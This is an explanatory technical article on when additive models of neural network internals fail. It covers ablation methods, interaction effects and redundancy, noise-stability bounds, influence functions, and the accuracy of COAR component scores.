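# When additive models of neural network internals stop working, and what fails first

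## What is an additive model of a network, and how can it be wrong?

An additive model of a neural network predicts how the network's output changes when someone alters several of its parts at once. It gives each part a fixed score and adds up the scores of the altered parts. The parts may be pieces of the trained network that a researcher switches off, examples that a developer leaves out of the training data, or sets of weight changes that a developer adds to an existing network. Neural networks are nonlinear, so the sum is not guaranteed to be accurate. Researchers still rely on additive models, often without saying so. For example, anyone who measures the damage from removing each component alone, and then uses those measurements to draw conclusions about removing ten of them together, has used an additive model.

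### Transformers and the logit difference

Many of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

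Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer moves information between token positions using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the tokens up to the current one, mixes information from their positions according to those weights, and adds the mixture to the stream at the current position. An MLP layer acts on one position at a time, passing its vector through a set of nonlinear neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum.

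The final vector is therefore a sum, with one term for the embedding and one for each head and MLP layer. The network as a whole is still not additive, because each term depends on what earlier terms added to the stream, so changing an early head also changes what later heads compute.

To study a behaviour, researchers need one number that measures it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". The paper's main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

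The choice of measure affects whether effects add up. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference because it is a mostly linear function of the residual stream, so a head that adds a fixed amount to the stream shifts the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. The effects of two components can add up exactly in logits but not in probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

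### One function of a set

$N$ is a collection of parts, $S$ is any subset of $N$, and $f(S)$ is the output measure when exactly the parts in $S$ are present. Researchers study functions of this form in three lines of work.

In component ablation, the parts are units of a trained network, such as attention heads or the filters of an image classifier, and $f(S)$ is the output on one input after the researcher has overridden everything outside $S$. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) takes this approach. In data attribution, the parts are training examples, and $f(S)$ is the output, on one test input, of a network trained on $S$ alone. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) fits predictors of that output. In model merging, the parts are task vectors, which *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines as the fine-tuned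 weights minus the weights of the base model. Here $f(S)$ is the output of a network whose weights are the base weights plus the task vectors in $S$. The weights add exactly by construction, but the outputs may not.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that attribution to components, training data and input features differs mainly in perspective and shares techniques, namely perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. The similarity is mathematical, but the interventions differ. Ablation overrides part of a trained network, while dropping a training example means training a new network, so evidence that additive models work in one setting does not automatically apply to another.

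In all three settings the additive model is a constant plus a sum of scores:

$$g(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

Additive models are appealing because they describe many possible ablations with few numbers. One image classifier that Shah and colleagues study has 2,306 filters, and the number of possible sets of filters to ablate has 695 digits. An additive model predicts the effect of ablating any of these sets using 2,307 numbers. A researcher can obtain the scores by removing parts one at a time, by estimating the effects of those removals from gradients, or by fitting the scores to the outcomes of many random removals.

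### What "absent" means for a component

A developer can leave out a training example by training without it, but a researcher cannot simply leave out a component of a finished network, because later layers still take its output as input. The researcher has to ablate the component, which means overwriting its output or its weights, and must choose the replacement values.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another, randomly chosen input. Each method has a flaw. Zero is arbitrary, and later layers may depend on the component's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and preferred the mean. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) also calls mean ablation the conservative choice,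 since it keeps the average output and removes only what varies with the input. But the average may be a value that never occurs. For example, if the activations of two neurons are always spread evenly around a circle, their mean is the centre, which no input produces. A resampled value does occur naturally, but it carries information about the wrong input.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from ablating a component into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value, which can make the network process the input as though it were a different one, or push later activations into states that never arose in training. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that harms the network least. On the Mary-and-John task, for the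 median head or MLP layer, the loss under this optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. By this accounting, at least two thirds of the typical component's importance, as measured with those three methods, came from the replacement value. Importance scores, and any failure of those scores to add up, therefore depend on the ablation method.

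Even with a better replacement value, ablating a component differs from training a network without it. A network trained without a given head would have distributed its computation differently across the others. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) compared the two procedures in networks that label each element of a sequence. Where the normalisation step pooled statistics along the sequence, their results differed by roughly an order of magnitude. The paper attributes the gap to a path that the component shared with the rest of the network. Ablation also cuts this shared path, so the loss attributed to the component includes the loss from cutting the path. An ablation score measures how one trained network behaves with a part overwritten, and is poor evidence about how the network would have developed without that part.

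### Effects and interactions

Start from the full set and count a loss of output as positive. The effect of removing a set $A$ is then

$$D(A) = f(N) - f(N \setminus A)$$

With one part in $A$ this is a single effect, and with several it is a joint effect. The interaction of two parts is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

$$I(i,j) = D(\{i,j\}) - D(\{i\}) - D(\{j\})$$

If the interaction is positive, removing the components together does more damage than the sum of their individual effects, and the effects are called super-additive. If it is negative, they are sub-additive. When the output measure is a loss, an increase counts as a positive effect because higher loss is worse.

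Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use the same convention and extend it to larger sets. The interaction of three parts is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting the three single effects and the three pairwise interactions, and interactions among more parts are defined the same way. The joint effect of any set then exactly equals the sum of its single effects and all the interactions within it. For 20 parts, that sum has 1,048,575 terms. An additive model built from single effects keeps only 20 of them, so it is accurate only if the others are small or cancel out.

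### Either part, or both

Two parts are enough to lose that bet. Let the output be 1 or 0, and compare a network in which either part suffices with one that needs both:

| Parts present | Output if either suffices | Output if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

When either A or B is enough on its own, removing just one doesn't reduce performance because the other remains. Removing both reduces it by 1, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. Single ablations give both parts a score of zero, and the sum of those scores wrongly predicts that removing both will have no effect.

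When the output needs both parts, ablating either one lowers it from 1 to 0. Ablating both also lowers it by 1, because the output can't fall below 0. The interaction is therefore 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Adding the two single effects predicts a drop of 2, which would put the output at −1.

We can also measure the interaction by starting from the empty set, adding parts, and counting a gain as positive. In the redundant network, adding A or B alone gains 1, and adding both still gains only 1, so the interaction is −1. In the network that needs both parts, adding either alone gains nothing and adding both gains 1, so the interaction is +1. These signs are the reverse of those from removal, as they always are for two parts, because the removal interaction is $f(\{A\}) + f(\{B\}) - f(\{A,B\}) - f(\varnothing)$ and the addition interaction is its negative. Redundancy is therefore super-additive when ablating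 a full network and sub-additive when building one up, so "super-additive" and "sub-additive" are ambiguous unless the starting point is stated.

The starting point also determines which parts an experiment can find. Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish noising, which patches corrupted activations into a clean run, from denoising, which patches clean activations into a corrupted run. Noising one part at a time misses A and B when either is enough to produce the output, and denoising one part at a time misses them when the output needs both. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this asymmetry to classify connections. They call a connection an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and an ADDER, or plain sum,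 if both do. In their experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function. This method works only if the two procedures are equally sensitive. Otherwise, some plain sums look like gates.

Fitting the scores to all four rows of the table, instead of taking them from single ablations, only partly solves the problem. Least squares gives A and B a score of 0.5 each in the redundant network, so they no longer look irrelevant. But it also gives them 0.5 each in the network that needs both, so the scores don't show whether the network can do without one of them. Only the constant differs (0.25 for the redundant network, −0.25 for the other), and every prediction is off by 0.25.

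Testing pairs doesn't fully solve the problem either. With three interchangeable parts, removing any one or two has no effect, and the effect of 1 from removing all three comes entirely from the three-way interaction.

Trained networks show both signs in weaker forms. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that GPT-2 small still did well on the name task when any one MLP layer except the first was removed, but failed completely when all eleven MLP layers after the first were removed. This is consistent with redundancy but doesn't prove it, because removing that many layers might break the task anyway. In transformers trained on a sorting task, *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) found a group of components that reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1% each when ablated alone and by 43.8% when ablated together. The paper's headline ratio of 14 compares the joint drop with the average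 single drop, not with the sum of the single drops, so the size of the interaction depends on how many components were in the group.

*Accordion* (2026) reports a sub-additive case in a language model that repeats some of its layers to gain depth. Removing each of three adjacent repetitions on its own raised the loss by amounts that sum to 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token, but removing all three together raised it by only 8.07 thousandths. Across four such triplets, the joint effect was 15–33% of the sum of the individual effects, compared with 96–103% for four triplets of spaced-out layers. The same network can therefore be almost additive over some sets of layers and far from additive over others of the same size.

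It is still an open question how common pure redundancy is. Philosophers call it overdetermination, as when Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would have shattered it. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) warns that single ablations systematically miss such causes, but adds that when several components push towards the same output, their contributions more often add than duplicate one another, so removing any one of them has a visible effect. As of that paper, nobody had shown strict overdetermination in a large language model, though researchers had documented something similar in backup components, which matter little until the main component fails.

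### Four errors and the measures that catch them

An additive model can rank sets of parts wrongly, get the size or direction of their effects wrong, or give a score of zero to something that matters. Common measures of fit are sensitive to different errors. Pearson correlation measures how closely predictions and true values follow a straight rising line, whatever its slope and intercept. Rank correlation compares only the two orderings. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the squared prediction errors to the squared deviations of the true values from their mean, and it is negative when the predictions do worse than always predicting that mean. Mean absolute error is the average size of the prediction errors, in the units of the output.

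Suppose that four ablations truly cost 1, 2, 3 and 4:

| Error | Predicted costs | Pearson | Rank | Explained variance | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ranking | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Wrong magnitude | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.25 |
| Wrong sign | −4, −3, −2, −1 | 1 | 1 | −19 | 5 |
| Zero for a part that matters | 1, 2, 3, 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −2.2 | 1 |

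Both correlations are perfect when predictions are half the true size, and also when every harmful ablation is predicted to be helpful. Explained variance and absolute error detect both faults, but some papers report the squared Pearson correlation as explained variance, and that version misses them too. Absolute error can miss a wrong ranking. It is lowest in the row with the wrong ranking, and when all the true effects are close together, it can be tiny even if the predicted order is arbitrary.

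In practice, an additive model can rank effects correctly but get their sizes wrong. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) predicted the effect of removing groups of training points, up to a quarter of the data, from logistic regression models. For test predictions and test losses, their estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. Rank correlations with the effects measured by retraining ran from 0.89 to 0.99, yet the absolute and relative errors could be large, and the estimates were mostly too small. The sums could therefore be used to choose which group matters most, but not to determine how far a prediction will move. Shah and colleagues judge their component scores by Pearson correlation, which tests whether predictions rise and fall in proportion with the outcomes but not whether their absolute level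 is right.

If an additive model gives one component among thousands the wrong sign, none of the four measures changes much. Ablating that component and comparing the effect with the model's prediction checks the sign directly.

Wrong scores of zero are the hardest to catch, because they affect no measure unless the test includes a set that exposes them. Without the fourth ablation in the last row of the table, that row's remaining predictions are perfect on every measure. Random testing can easily miss such a set. If each set ablates 5% of the components, the fraction that Shah and colleagues used to fit scores for their two largest image classifiers, about one set in 400 includes both members of a given redundant pair, and about one in 8,000 includes all three members of a redundant trio. Inspecting the intact network more closely may not help. Gong and colleagues prove, by constructing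 an example, that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations and gradients, and zero effect when ablated alone. Any score computed from those quantities must be the same for both, and the two can be told apart only after someone removes the part that the backup stands in for.

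## Why would sums work in a nonlinear network at all?

Two arguments explain why sums can predict well in a network that isn't additive. The local argument is that a smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so the effects of small changes roughly add. The statistical argument is that even when the changes are large, interactions may account for little of the variation in output across random sets of removals. These arguments hold under different conditions and justify different scores.

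### Small changes add up

Give each part a dial that reads 1 when the part is fully present and 0 when it is gone. For a component, the dial blends the normal output with the replacement value. For a training example it sets the example's weight in the training loss, and for a task vector it multiplies the added weights. The network's output is then a function $F$ of the dials. Turning two of them down by $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ gives, by Taylor expansion around the full set,

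$$F(1-\varepsilon_1,\,1-\varepsilon_2) = F(1,1) - \varepsilon_1F_1 - \varepsilon_2F_2 + \tfrac12\varepsilon_1^2F_{11} + \tfrac12\varepsilon_2^2F_{22} + \varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2F_{12} + \dots$$

where the subscripts on $F$ denote derivatives. A term that contains only $\varepsilon_1$ also appears when the first dial turns alone, so it belongs to that part's single effect, and likewise for $\varepsilon_2$. Subtracting both single effects from the joint effect, with losses counted as positive, leaves

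$$I(1,2) \approx -\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2F_{12}$$

$F_{12}$ is the curvature between the two changes, the rate at which turning one dial alters the effect of the other. Turning the first dial shifts the slope along the second by about $\varepsilon_1F_{12}$. Over a distance $\varepsilon_2$, that shift changes the output by about $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2F_{12}$, which is the error from adding the two effects. Halving both changes therefore roughly halves each single effect but quarters the error. The formula is exact even for large turns if $F_{12}$ is replaced by its average over all the dial settings in between. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for activation patching.

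The two-part networks from the previous section show when small changes add. If the output needs both parts, let $F = ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are the dial readings. Turning one dial down from 1 to 0.9 lowers $F$ by 0.1, and turning both down lowers it by 0.19, so the sum of the single effects, 0.2, is off by about 5%. With both dials at zero, the sum is off by 100%. If either part suffices, let $F = a + b - ab$. Turning down one dial alone, by any amount, leaves $F$ unchanged, while turning both down by $\varepsilon$ lowers $F$ by $\varepsilon^2$. The sum of the single effects is zero, so it misses the whole joint effect, however small the change. Small changes therefore add only where the single effects aren't close to zero, a condition that pure redundancy violates.

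Dividing a network into smaller parts doesn't make the sum of their effects more accurate. If someone ablates $m$ equal parts and every pair has the same small cross term, the total of the single effects grows with $m$, but the total of the pair terms grows with $m(m-1)/2$. The sum's accuracy therefore depends on the total change, not the size of each part. If the cross terms have mixed signs, they partly cancel, and the sum can stay accurate as many more parts are ablated.

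Data attribution is the most favourable setting for the local argument, because each of $N$ training examples carries only $1/N$ of the weight in the average loss. An influence function, as Koh and colleagues describe it, measures the effect of removing an infinitesimal amount of that weight and extrapolates linearly to complete removal. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that influences add because of this first-order approximation. Retraining itself is not additive. Their second-order version includes a term for each pair of examples, scaled by $1/N^2$. One such term is negligible, but a group containing a tenth of the data has enough pairs for the total to matter.

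The local argument covers only small changes, so it doesn't guarantee that sums will predict the effects of ablation, which removes a component's contribution entirely. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, tested how quickly sums lose accuracy as interventions grow, using a small transformer trained on synthetic sequences. At one intervention size, sums of gradient-based scores explained 94.3% of the variance in the effects of unseen combined interventions. When the interventions were 60% larger, the figure fell to 81.8%. The network's response was saturating, so the true effects were smaller than the gradients implied. Multiplying every score by one fitted constant raised the figure to 96.0%.

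The model is still additive after that repair, because it sums the rescaled scores. The larger interventions had moved the network out of the range where its gradients were accurate, yet their effects still nearly added, so something other than the small size of an intervention must explain why sums work.

It is also hard to tell in advance how large a change the local argument covers, because that depends on the curvature of everything downstream of the change. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compared this downstream curvature with the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function in three model families. The downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04), so inspecting a component by itself won't show whether changes to it are small enough.

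### Additive on average

For the statistical argument, a researcher keeps each part independently with probability $p$, removes the rest, and asks how well an additive model predicts the output on average over such draws. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, answer this for training examples with a kind of Fourier expansion. Let $x_i$ be 1 if part $i$ is present and 0 if not, and rescale it to have mean 0 and variance 1:

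$$z_i = \frac{x_i - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Any function of the set of parts can then be written in exactly one way as

$$f = \sum_{U \subseteq N} c_U \prod_{i \in U} z_i$$

The coefficient of the empty set is the average output. The degree-1 coefficients $c_i$ measure the effects of single parts, and those of degree 2 and above measure interactions. Under this sampling the products are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, so the mean square of $f$ is the sum of the squared coefficients.

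This makes the best additive fit easy to find. The squared error of any candidate splits into a separate piece for each coefficient. The best candidate matches the constant and every $c_i$ exactly, which makes the score of part $i$ equal to $c_i/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and it can do nothing about the rest. Its mean squared error is the total squared weight of degree 2 and above:

$$\text{residual} = \sum_{|U| \ge 2} c_U^2$$

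Saunshi and colleagues use noise stability to explain why a trained network should put little weight on the higher degrees. Noise stability compares the network's outputs on two random sets of parts. The second set is made from the first by going through the parts one at a time. With probability $\rho$ a part stays as it was, present or absent, and otherwise a fresh draw decides whether it is present. The normalised noise stability $h(\rho)$ is the average product of the two outputs, divided by the mean square of one output. It equals 1 if the redrawing never changes the output.

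A product of $k$ parts contributes to $h(\rho)$ with its squared weight multiplied by $\rho^k$, because a fresh draw of any one of the $k$ parts destroys the correlation. If $R$ is the residual's share of the mean square, everything in $R$ shrinks by at least $\rho^2$. Hence $h(\rho) \le (1-R) + \rho^2R$, which rearranges to

$$R \le \frac{1-h(\rho)}{1-\rho^2}$$

Redrawing part of the set changes the interactions faster than it changes the rest of the output, so an output that barely changes when much of the set is redrawn can't contain much interaction.

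There is a reason to expect such stability for training data. Two overlapping training sets share a common core and differ only in fresh samples from the same source, and a test prediction shouldn't depend much on which fresh samples the network got. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, note that the same mathematics covers the ablation of components. But the reason for expecting stability doesn't carry over to components, because a transformer's heads aren't interchangeable samples from one source, and removing a different half of them may leave a very different network.

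### What the noise-stability measurements show

Saunshi and colleagues measured noise stability on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each of three values of $\rho$ (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), they trained 12,000 classifiers on random halves of a set of 10,000 training images. The output was the margin, the logarithm of the ratio of the correct label's probability to the highest probability of any other label. Of 1,000 test images, about 44% had a normalised noise stability above 0.9, and almost half had an estimated residual below 0.1. The fit was worst for images near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero.

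These numbers are weaker evidence for additivity than they look, because they are shares of the output's mean square, not its variance. The mean square includes the constant, which an additive model can always fit exactly. If a margin has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, its noise stability is at least 0.99 even if all the variation comes from interactions. At the values of $\rho$ in the experiment, a stability above 0.9 is only possible if the constant supplies at least 87.5% of the mean square. For the 44% of images above 0.9, the bound therefore shows that the output varied little relative to its average, but not how much of that variation was additive. The poor fit near the boundary is also partly arithmetic, since an average near zero removes the constant from the denominator. Fitted datamodels provide better evidence about the variation itself, because they have to predict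 the outputs of newly trained networks.

The expansion has a practical use that doesn't depend on these numbers. By measuring noise stability at several values of $\rho$ and fitting a polynomial, a researcher can estimate the residual of the best additive model without fitting that model, and the number of networks to train doesn't grow with the number of examples. Karchmer and colleagues build on this to check scores that someone else has computed. A mean squared error of 0.22 may look acceptable, but it is poor if the best additive model would have reached 0.022. Comparing the two errors shows whether the scores are bad or the function isn't additive.

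### Thresholds can make group effects explode

Saunshi and colleagues also construct a case in which summing fails badly. A network classifies a test image correctly only if more than half of a cluster of closely related training examples are present, and the output is 1 or 0. Take a cluster of 11 examples and $p = 0.9$. Deleting one example costs 0.0013 on average, because the other ten nearly always contain enough. Deleting two costs 0.008, three times the sum of the single effects. Deleting five costs 0.47, which is 70 times the sum. In the general case, when $p$ is above one half and $k$ is a fixed fraction of the cluster, they derive a ratio that grows roughly as

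$$\frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2(1-p)}\right)^{k-1}$$

and so is exponential in the size of the group.

Measuring log-odds instead of probability can make group effects add exactly. This happens if the probability of the right label is a sigmoid function of the number of related examples present, because its log-odds are then a linear function of that number. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this may be why datamodels, which predict margins instead of probabilities, work as well as they do. They note that in the original datamodel experiments, the effect of removing a group grew at most in proportion to its size, far more slowly than exponentially. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't confirm it, because they assumed that the network's response is sigmoid.

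### Redundancy and dependence at different removal rates

The quality of the fit also depends on $p$, and two parts are enough to show how. Write $q = 1-p$ for the probability of removal and $s^2 = pq$ for the variance of each $x_i$. If either part suffices, the output is 0 only when both are missing, so $f = 1-(1-x_A)(1-x_B)$. If both are needed, $f = x_Ax_B$. Substituting $x_i = p + sz_i$ gives

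$$f_{\text{either}} = (1-q^2) + qs\,(z_A+z_B) - s^2z_Az_B$$

$$f_{\text{both}} = p^2 + ps\,(z_A+z_B) + s^2z_Az_B$$

The variance is the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant. The additive model captures the two degree-1 terms, so the share of the variance that it explains is

$$\frac{2q^2s^2}{2q^2s^2+s^4} = \frac{2(1-p)}{2-p} \ \text{ if either suffices,} \qquad \frac{2p^2s^2}{2p^2s^2+s^4} = \frac{2p}{1+p} \ \text{ if both are needed}$$

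| Keep-probability $p$ | Either suffices: score of each part | Either suffices: variance explained | Both needed: score of each part | Both needed: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 18% | 0.9 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 95% | 0.1 | 18% |

An additive model fits redundant parts poorly when few parts are removed, and serially dependent parts poorly when many are removed. With few removals, a redundant part's substitute is nearly always still present, so removing the part alone rarely matters, and almost all the variation comes from the rare cases where both are removed. With many removals, the substitute is usually gone, and the part behaves like an ordinary one. By contrast, removing a part that needs a partner matters nearly every time while the partner is present, but hardly ever once so many parts are removed that the partner is probably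 missing too.

When few parts are removed, more redundancy makes the additive model fit worse. With three interchangeable parts and $p = 0.9$, it explains only 3% of the variance. For a redundant pair at $p = 0.95$, the rate used in Shah and colleagues' largest classifiers, it explains less than 10%.

The squared interaction coefficient is $p^2q^2$ in both networks, so at $p = 0.9$ the additive model has the same mean squared error, 0.0081, in the 18% column as in the 95% column. The percentages differ because the single parts cause much more variation in one network than in the other. A low explained variance can mean that the interactions are large, or only that the single effects are small.

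A good fit at one value of $p$ also doesn't guarantee a good fit at another. Saunshi and colleagues concede that an arbitrary function could behave very differently at 0.5 and 0.6, although they expect a network trained on 20% more data to change little. Real networks have both redundant parts and parts that depend on each other, so the fit need not steadily improve or worsen as the ablation fraction grows.

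### Leave-one-out scores and regression scores measure different things

The scores in the table change with $p$ as well, because a regression score is an average. Saunshi and colleagues prove that it equals the mean difference that part $i$ makes over random draws of all the other parts:

$$w_i = \mathbb{E}\left[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\right], \qquad S \text{ drawn from the other parts}$$

A leave-one-out score is the same difference measured in a single context, with everything else present. For a part that has a perfect substitute, this score is 0, while the regression score is $1-p$, the probability that the substitute is missing. The two scores agree if the network is additive, and they converge as $p$ approaches 1, but otherwise more data will not make them agree. An influence function measures the slope at the full set, which can differ from the leave-one-out score when removing one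 example is too large a change for the slope to predict its effect accurately.

With $p = 1/2$, the regression score is the Banzhaf value from game theory, which measures how often one voter's vote decides the outcome when every coalition is equally likely. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that unweighted regression over all subsets gives this value, and *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) proves a corresponding result for other sampling probabilities.

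The right score depends on how much of the network will be removed. The leave-one-out score suits removing a single head from an intact network, while pruning a third of the network calls for an average over contexts in which a third is missing. A gap between the two scores proves that the part interacts with others. A redundant part, for example, would have a leave-one-out score near zero but a clearly positive regression score.

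Even perfectly estimated scores discard information, as the identical scores in the table's middle row show. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that different functions can share one set of scores, and measures how much predictive accuracy is lost by reducing a function to its scores. One nonlinear predictor had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the outcomes of retraining when it predicted the outcome for each subset directly. The correlation on the same subsets fell to 0.386 when its predictions were condensed into one score per example and those scores were summed.

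### A good average says little about one chosen set

The statistical argument covers random sets, but researchers usually want to know about a particular set, such as the heads they believe carry out a task. Random draws seldom remove every member of a given set (for ten parts at $p = 0.9$, one draw in ten billion does), so errors on that set barely affect the average. Saunshi and colleagues' bound therefore allows the average effect of deleting a particular group of $k$ parts to differ from the best additive model's prediction by up to that model's root-mean-square error multiplied by $(1-p)^{-k/2}$. For ten parts, the multiplier is 32 at $p = 0.5$ and 100,000 at $p = 0.9$.

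The redundant pair shows the effect on a small scale. At $p = 0.9$, the additive model has a root-mean-square error of only 0.09. But when both parts are removed, it predicts an output of 0.81, while the true output is 0.

The way people choose sets makes matters worse, because they tend to pick parts with high scores or similar functions, and similar parts are the likeliest to interact. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that this goes wrong even in linear regression with exact leave-one-out effects. They consider $c$ identical copies of a training point whose leverage, the pull of its label on the model's prediction at that same point, is $\ell$. Removing all the copies has

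$$\frac{c\,(1-\ell)}{1-c\,\ell}$$

times the effect of removing one. For three copies with a leverage of 0.3 the ratio is 21, where the sum gives 3. Picking the points with the largest single effects can therefore miss a cluster of duplicates that matters far more as a group. The opposite failure also occurs. Two points can each push a prediction up when removed, yet removing both moves it less than removing one of them.

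Heo and colleagues found that such errors hurt performance in practice. They selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Selecting the examples with the best individual influence scores gave 19% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 47% for a random selection. Adding the pairwise term to the same procedure raised accuracy to 53%, which suggests that summing the scores was part of the problem, not just the scores themselves.

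Erramilli fitted an additive model of individual heads in GPT-2 small to 239 sampled ablations on the Mary-and-John task, and it explained 76% of the variance in held-out ablations. In the same circuit, ablating the three heads that copy the right name to the output lowered the logit difference by 0.463, and ablating eight known backup heads lowered it by 0.350. These effects sum to 0.813, but ablating both groups together lowered the logit difference by 1.869.

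## How far can ablation go before the sum stops predicting?

The most direct test of an additive model is to predict the effect of ablating untested sets of components, then ablate them and compare the results with the predictions. Shah and colleagues ran this test on large networks in 2024 with COAR (component attribution via regression). Their sums predicted the effects well for random sets of up to about 15% of the components. Evidence about larger or deliberately chosen sets comes mostly from pruning studies, which measure how far performance falls but seldom check whether a sum would have predicted the fall.

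### How COAR fits and tests its scores

COAR takes a trained network, one input and a fixed ablation fraction. It zeroes the weights of a random set containing exactly that fraction of the components, runs the network on the input, and records the correct-class margin (the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit). It repeats this tens of thousands of times with new random sets, then fits a linear regression that predicts the margin from which components were left intact. The regression's coefficients are the component scores. Each input gets its own regression, because a filter that helps the network recognise watches may do nothing for flowers.

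To test the scores, Shah and colleagues drew new random sets and predicted the margin for each one from the summed scores. They then ran the ablated network and computed the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured margins, separately for each input. These are the averages over inputs:

| Network and inputs | Components | Fitting fraction | Correlation on unseen sets |
|---|---|---|---|
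| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 photographs | 2,306 | 10% | 0.74 at 10%, 0.70 at 12.5%, 0.68 at 15% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 22,720 | 5% | 0.65 at 5% |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 | 2.5% | 0.89 at 1%, 0.85 at 2.5%, 0.83 at 5% |
| Phi-2, yes/no reading questions | 55,552 | 2.5% | 0.66 at 1%, 0.66 at 2.5%, 0.58 at 5% |

The two ResNets are image classifiers, and their components are convolution filters. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and many more photographs than CIFAR-10. In the two language models, the components are single weight vectors (GPT-2) or blocks of ten (Phi-2). For GPT-2, the output is the margin averaged over every token of a story. This may help explain GPT-2's high correlations, because averaging smooths out interactions that affect only a few tokens.

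Each ResNet-50 test ablated 1,136 filters at once. COAR's predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured results. Summing leave-one-out effects, the best of the four alternative methods, reached only 0.34. Both methods add up scores for individual filters, so much of the leave-one-out error comes from using scores measured in an intact network rather than from adding them.

### Not all of the error is interaction

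A correlation of 0.65 means that the sums account for about 42% of the variance in the margins, even after the best possible rescaling. Some of the other 58% comes from interactions, but some comes from estimating 22,720 scores from only 100,000 ablations. If the regression is plain least squares and the interactions behave like random noise, the correlation on unseen sets should be roughly

$$r \approx \frac{L}{\sqrt{L + (1-L)\,\dfrac{d}{m-d}}}$$

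where $L$ is the share of variance that the best additive model would explain, $d$ is the number of scores and $m$ is the number of ablations. One of Shah and colleagues' own results provides a check. When they fitted the ResNet-18 scores to a fifth of the ablations, the correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.65, and the formula gives 0.63.

By this estimate, the best additive model would explain about 53% of the variance for ResNet-50 rather than 42%. The correction is larger for Phi-2, from 44% to about 69%, because it had fewer than two ablations per score. The corrected figures are rough and would be lower if the solver used regularisation to limit the noise. But with a correction this large, Phi-2's lower correlations are poor evidence that it is less additive than GPT-2, whose scores Shah and colleagues fitted to twice as many ablations.

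### The best scores change with the ablation fraction

Within the tested range, predictions get worse gradually as the ablation fraction grows. For a ResNet-50 adapted to chest X-rays, the correlation also fell, from 0.7 at 5% to 0.6 at 10%. This may be because larger ablations involve more interaction, so that no set of scores would predict their effects well, or because the scores suit only the fraction at which COAR fitted them.

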